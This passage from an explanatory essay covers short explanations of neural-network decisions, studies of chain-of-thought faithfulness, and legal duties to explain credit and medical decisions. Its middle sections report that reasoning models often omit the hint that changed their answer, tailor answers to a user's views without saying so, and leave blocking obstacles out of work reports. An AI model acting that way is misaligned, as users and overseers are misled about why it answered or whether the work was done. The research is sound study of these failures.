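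Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard when the model is a neural network. A program has to search through all the possible short lists, and merely scoring one list means counting over an astronomical number of copies. Fidelity error is much easier to estimate from a sample of copies, and Koriche and colleagues prove that it limits the other error:

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

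A higher *σ* makes the copies resemble the original more closely. With five features, the multiplier is 4.8 at *σ* = 1, where 27% of features flip, and 1.3 at *σ* = 3, where about 5% flip. A low fidelity error therefore guarantees a fairly low relevance error, but an explanation with a low relevance error can still describe the model badly elsewhere.

The researchers don't assume that a good short explanation exists. They guarantee, with high probability, a relevance error of at most

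$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,(v^* + \varepsilon)$$

where $v^*$ is the fidelity error of the best explanation with *k* features on the sampled copies, and *ε* allows for the limited size of the sample. More copies make *ε* smaller but leave $v^*$ where it is. These are estimation error and approximation error again, with the model's own outputs in place of real outcomes. If a decision depends on a hundred small contributions, no amount of sampling will make five of them an adequate account of it.

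Koriche and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, explaining ten decisions for each. They allowed five nonzero weights per explanation, used 5,000 altered copies and set *σ* to 1. The table shows relevance errors for five of the classification tasks. LIME, a widely used program, also fits a short linear formula to altered copies but doesn't require the formula to match the model on the original case.

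| Task | Yes-or-no features | Best-fit method | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 17 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 20 | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| Musk molecules | 644 | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| Speed dating | 180 | 19.6% | 25.7% |
| Duplicate place listings (Nomao) | 149 | 22.5% | 40.5% |

Five weights are nearly enough to explain a credit approval, but for the place listings more than a fifth of the matching copies get the opposite decision. The number of features doesn't determine the error, since the musk data have the most features but only a middling error. Individual decisions within the same dataset also differ widely, which the averages don't show.

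In all 160 tasks, LIME failed to reproduce the model's output. Its fidelity error was sometimes lower than the best-fit method's, because it did not have to match the original case and could fit the copies better. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. In tests on four datasets, the researchers' methods did better with 100 copies than LIME did with 100,000. The errors of the researchers' methods stopped falling after 1,000 to 5,000 copies, and only a longer or different explanation could remove the error that remained.

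The test measures these errors on artificial cases. Many of the yes-or-no features are bands of a single measurement, such as income, and the test flips each one separately, so a copy of an applicant may belong to two income bands at once, or to none. An explanation could score badly because the network behaves strangely on these impossible applicants, or score well on them and still mislead real applicants.

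### How many questions it takes to find the factors

Even when a decision depends on only a few features, an analyst who cannot see inside the model has to find them. LIME and a similar program, KernelSHAP, do this by hiding features at random and recording how the output changes. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats each of these queries to the model as a message over a noisy channel, which can carry only a limited amount of information.

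If *k* out of *d* features matter and every combination is equally likely, identifying the right one takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. When each query supplies at most *C* bits, the number of queries *T* has to satisfy, approximately,

$$T > \frac{k\log_2(d/k)}{C}$$

There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four features from 100, so identifying the right four takes 22 bits. At half a bit per query, an analyst needs at least 44 queries. Choosing ten features from a million takes 178 bits, or at least 355 queries. The requirement grows slowly because each doubling of the number of features adds only about one bit per feature named. With too few queries, the chance of naming exactly the right features tends to zero as the problem grows, whatever method the analyst uses. An explanation that gives a weight to every feature needs far more queries, at least in proportion to the total number of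 features.

In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, trying all 66 pairs found the right one with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. The lasso needed more queries, and ordinary regression needed the most. The choice of features affected the result in a test with a photograph of an astronaut, where the "model" added up the brightness of the face. With 800 queries, an explanation based on about 10,000 separate pixels failed to locate the face, while one based on about 60 larger patches succeeded.

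The sparse version of this theory assumes that exactly *k* features matter, which isn't true in Ana's case. A program set to find four decisive facts would still return four, even though no four facts decide her case. The proof that enough queries will succeed also assumes that the output is the sum of the features' separate effects, plus random noise. When Karakaya and Ercetin added strong interactions between features, the methods they tested kept making mistakes even without noise.

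They also cite a result by Rao about whether a good short explanation can exist. Rao measures an explanation's length by the shortest computer program that computes the same outputs. An explanation that is much simpler than the model by this measure must get some of the model's outputs wrong. But a short program can use many factors. "Count the facts on each side" is a very short program for Ana's score, although it uses all 100 facts.

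Another approach gives up brevity to keep the explanation exact. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) does this for small networks whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum. Each pattern of active neurons corresponds to a region of inputs where the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The method lists the inequalities that define the region and the decision, then deletes any that follow from the others. The remaining inequalities describe the network's behaviour in that region exactly.

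That list can have more than ten inequalities, however, and each one may involve every input. It also covers only one region, and a network with *n* neurons could have up to 2ⁿ regions (about a million for 20 neurons), though many of them can't occur in practice. Woods and colleagues prefer this approach to the common practice of training a simpler stand-in for the network, which performs worse and may misdescribe the original. The stand-in's mistakes reduce fidelity if it only supplies explanations, and accuracy if an organization uses it to make the decisions.

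### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Language models can give their reasons in words, and reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. This working looks like a full record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it is by planting a known cause of the answer.

Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The accounts that left the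 hint out tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double its rate in the Anthropic study. The gap may reflect Young's more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, or differences in how the two studies judged the reasoning.

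That last difference strongly affects the results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases give overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The table compares the methods with the lowest and highest overall rates. In the first, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second counted any case that matched a list of phrases as faithful and sent the rest to a panel of models.

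| Hint | Strict judge | Phrase list and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the reasoning mentions the professor, but only about half presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention may be enough to show a reader what the model saw, but it doesn't explain why the model chose C. The method also affects how the models rank, since Qwen3.5-27B is first by the lenient method and seventh by the strict one.

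Published rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, but every study finds a substantial number of omissions. Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps or harms. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios closer to ordinary work than exam questions with hints. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's political views. This information appears either in the user's message or in the results of a software tool, such as an email search. It is either a plain summary or the raw emails, from which the model has to infer the user's views.

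The researchers looked at answers that took the user's side and checked whether the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer. Such statements were less common in all 15 models when the cue came from a tool than when the same text came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The statements were also less common in all 15 when the model had to infer the user's preference. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models. For some of these, the gap narrowed because the reasoning became less explicit about cues in the user's message.

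This test is less conclusive about causes than the exam questions. Overall, only 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side, depending on the type of cue, so some may have agreed by coincidence and had no influence to disclose. A second judge also found higher rates of disclosure than the first for every model. Coincidence is less likely to explain the gaps between conditions, which appeared in every model and under both judges.

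An explanation can omit an influence without being a deliberate lie. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the possibility that a hint slightly biases the reasoning at many points, and that these biases add up without any sentence mentioning the hint. If so, the hint's influence would resemble Ana's score, with no single step to report. But a short explanation could still be more faithful by saying "the professor's opinion influenced this answer."

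### Shortening the reasoning

Making a reasoning model write less before it answers can make the answer worse. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, a model can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. A model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token, and the written steps let it reuse earlier results. Without them, it has to work out the answer in one go and may make a mistake. Asking for a short summary afterwards, such as "I multiplied the tens and units separately", doesn't change the answer, because the model has already written out the steps.

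The accuracy a model loses by writing less depends on the task and on which part of the reasoning is left out. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut off the reasoning of Claude models partway, or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the answers changed. Young reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. The answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks, but the model could reach it without them in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links such differences to the task's difficulty.

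Shortening an overlong chain of reasoning could improve accuracy. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. The end of the chain may be the safest place to cut. Young also cites Ye and colleagues, who found that tokens have less and less influence on the answer after about 70% to 85% of the chain. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, those are the last 150 to 300 tokens. Removing the same number from the middle of a calculation could do much more damage.

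Comparing models doesn't reveal a simple rule. The table shows the three models with the shortest typical reasoning in Young's hint experiment and the three with the longest. Accuracy was measured on the questions without hints.

| Model | Median reasoning, in tokens | Accuracy | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 86.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 71.8% | 39.7% |
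| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 73.3% | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 67.7% | 56.9% |

The two most accurate models in the table write the least. They also differ from the others in size and training, so this doesn't show that writing less would make the others more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to vary the length of one model's reasoning.

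Gema and colleagues varied how much each model reasoned, though they measured disclosure instead of accuracy. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, the models more often stated in their reasoning that they had decided to follow the user's preference. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling didn't improve as consistently. Shorter reasoning may therefore also be a less faithful record of some models' decisions.

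### Summarizing it afterwards

Users often see only the final answer, which leaves out most of the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to that hint.

| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
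| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the answer leaves out an influence that the reasoning appears to mention. The words searched for appeared only in the reasoning in 93% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers never contained them, and in 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. These figures are rough, because the search counted common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. A model that leaves out the professor has also given an incomplete account, but the prompts asked the models only to select an answer, not to explain it.

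A model's report on its finished work can have similar gaps. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who reads a report with such an omission may rely on work that the model never completed.

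The need to be brief wouldn't explain that omission, since "the March file was missing" is only five words. An instruction to report anything that blocked the work might be enough to get a fact that short included, but no instruction can make four reasons account for a decision that depended on a hundred.

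## What legal duties to explain decisions demand

The main American and European rules on credit decisions require an explanation of each decision after it is made, and none of them limits the model's length. A legal duty to explain could instead restrict the model itself, for example by allowing it only ten items. American lenders usually give four reasons for a refusal because of a remark in an official commentary; the law itself sets no limit.

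### Refusal letters in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that her score was too low does not meet the requirement for specific reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but warns that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must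 disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for the length of her credit history and 20 for missed payments. If people who only just passed average 25 and 30, her credit history is the main reason, because she falls 15 points short on it and 10 short on missed payments. If all applicants average 28 and 45, missed payments are the main reason, because she falls 25 points short on them and 18 short on credit history. A lender can therefore lawfully give different lists of reasons for the same refusal by the same model.

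Both methods assume that the model gives points for each factor, which a large neural network doesn't do. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar. It offers no solution for an applicant like Ana, whose refusal depended on 60 equally important facts. If all 60 are principal reasons, a list of four leaves out 56, and a list of 60 is far too long to be helpful by the commentary's standard.

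In a 2022 circular, according to Mondaq, the CFPB confirmed that lenders using black-box models must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if they don't fully understand the models' outputs. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders that tick a reason on the bureau's sample form when it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty didn't change, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The commentary makes no exception for complex models, and its accuracy requirement by itself rules out ticking a false reason.

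Regulation B therefore lets a lender use a model of any size to refuse people credit, as long as the lender can work out the real reasons for each refusal.

### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score and other information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

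In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what a company had to tell a woman about its automated processing of her data. The CJEU recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the process worked and of its result. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, even if the calculation is complex.

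Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet this duty. The CJEU considered neither concise and intelligible enough, even if perfectly accurate. The explanation is mainly meant to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it, and she can't do that with a formula she doesn't understand.

A formula and related details may still help an official check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. If a company objects that such details are trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

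The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This works well for Ana. Changing one fact from unfavourable to favourable lowers her score by 0.2, so the lender could truthfully tell her that any ten such changes would have got her the loan. That explanation is short and exact, but she would still need the list of 60 facts to act on it. The judgment requires explanations to be both concise and true to what the company did, but it doesn't settle what a company should do when no short list of facts would be true to what it did.

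This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but these can include some cases in which a lender makes the final decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) explains that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A new EU directive on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation, for a person to step in and for a review of the decision.

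### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it does so when an organization bases its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for judging creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

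She can then ask the organization that used the system, such as her bank, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The bank might explain that a model rated her a high risk, that a loan officer reviewed the rating, and that her existing debts mattered most. Article 86 doesn't require a specific number of reasons or restrict which kind of model the organization can use. It applies only where no other EU law gives her the same right.

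It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. These sections now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The regulation didn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

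But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that Article 86 will in practice follow the later timetable. The bank could also point to an exemption for high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply. The Act covers operators of those systems only if the design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts a bank that uses a credit model released in 2026 from Article 86 unless the model's design changes significantly. An applicant could reply that lawmakers named the sections they wanted to postpone and left Article 86 out. The bank seems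 to have the stronger argument, at least until December 2027.

Patients have a weaker claim to an explanation than borrowers do. Reed Smith notes that medical devices come under Annex I, with a deadline of 2 August 2028, while Article 86 covers only Annex III. If a hospital's treatment model is regulated only as a medical device, its patients therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation from the hospital.

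Article 13 gives the doctor some help. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This rule comes closest of all these to restricting the model, because it applies to the system itself, but it doesn't require the model to be short. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers could help meet the requirement by adding better explanations to an unchanged model.

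### Three possible rules for a frontier model

Suppose a bank or hospital wants a frontier model to read a person's whole file and recommend a decision. A regulator could require a short model, a few reasons for each decision, or a few reasons that also pass a fidelity test.

| Rule | Likely loss of accuracy | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model must be short | Small for ordinary loan data, larger for many treatment decisions | Applicants and patients whom the short model misjudges, and lenders through defaults |
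| A few reasons | None | People who rely on misleading reasons |
| A few reasons that pass a fidelity test | None if a person reviews the failures; if the organization must replace the model, up to the loss from a short model | The organization that pays for tests and reviews, or the people whom a replacement model misjudges |

A frontier model couldn't make the recommendation under the first rule, so the bank would have to use something like a points score. In the credit data that Rudin's group analysed, the best model had an AUC of 0.806 and an additive model with 11 features had 0.791. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width. To turn away half of the 100 future defaulters, the best model would also refuse about 100 people who would have repaid, and the additive model would refuse about 113. The 13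 extra people bear much of the loss, and they would probably never find out. A gap this small could be due to chance, but a frontier model that also read bank statements might do better than either model.

The loss would probably be larger in medicine. By the earlier estimate for the Singapore hospital, the points score would miss about seven more deaths per 1,000 admissions than the neural network. A short model also can't use raw heart traces or scans directly. A hospital might use the frontier model to read them and put "the scan looks abnormal" into a points score, but the doctor couldn't check that judgement.

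Requiring only a few reasons doesn't change the model's accuracy, but the reasons may mislead the people who rely on them. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. The advice was correct for her at 32, but she can't tell from the explanation that a complex model may treat a 34-year-old differently, or that it might refuse even someone who had saved more than the bank suggested.

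A doctor can make a similar mistake with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into one contribution for each feature. In an example with a heart disease model, the contribution from age rises as patients get older, but a particular patient's predicted risk falls with age. A doctor looking at a chart of the age contribution might conclude that this patient's predicted risk would rise, because the chart doesn't show that changing the patient's age also changes the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

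A fidelity test on altered copies of each application could catch some of these problems. If the regulator allowed a relevance error of at most 5%, the five-factor explanations that Koriche and colleagues tested would pass on average for credit approvals but fail for reoffending predictions. Those explanations were for networks trained on tables, and a frontier model would be harder to test. If the bank changes the income on an application form but leaves the old payslip in the file, the altered file describes an applicant who couldn't exist. Each copy also requires another run of the model. At an assumed one cent per run, 5,000 copies would cost $50 per refusal, so a bank might test only a sample of refusals and those that people contest.

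Günther and colleagues propose that developers also state the limits of an explanation on a card. In their example, a bank uses a model trained on German credit data to refuse an applicant who has no savings, and advises her to save 100 marks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result. The developer is thus responsible for working out what the applicant can safely conclude. The explanation also takes several sentences instead of one, even though the model is only a decision tree.

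The accuracy lost to a fidelity test depends on what happens when an explanation fails. If a loan officer reviews the case, the bank can keep its model, but it pays for the officer's time and the applicant waits. If the bank has to replace the model, it can choose the most accurate one whose explanations pass. A short model would pass because its items are the explanation, so the loss should be no larger than under a rule that requires a short model.

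### Whether some loss of accuracy is worth accepting

The argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is that people can contest decisions they understand. This mattered in CK's case because the information she received contradicted the decision. Readable models can also expose errors that no individual applicant or patient could find, as when doctors saw that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective.

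In the loan example, the short model wrongly refuses 113 people and the best model wrongly refuses 100. The two would end up equal if 13 of the 113, about one in nine, could use the explanation to get the decision reversed and nobody refused by the best model could do so. But people can usually show only that a fact is wrong, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody else. An applicant whose records are correct can't prove that she would have repaid. The short model is therefore more likely to make up for its lower accuracy where records contain many errors and appeals are easy.

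*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a 2026 paper on credit scoring, argues that generated explanations are inadequate and that decisions should be justifiable instead. For example, a loan officer might defend a refusal by showing that the applicant's debts are too high for her income, however the model reached its recommendation. The applicant could contest that reason without understanding the model. But if the model had relied on something else, the reason wouldn't satisfy the American rule, which requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered.

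The case against requiring explanations is that less accurate decisions harm the people the explanations are supposed to protect. A model's mistakes can affect everyone it assesses, but only people who ask for an explanation and can act on it benefit from being able to contest the decision. This objection is strongest in emergency care. If a short score fails to flag a patient who is getting worse, she may die before anyone knows there was a decision to contest.
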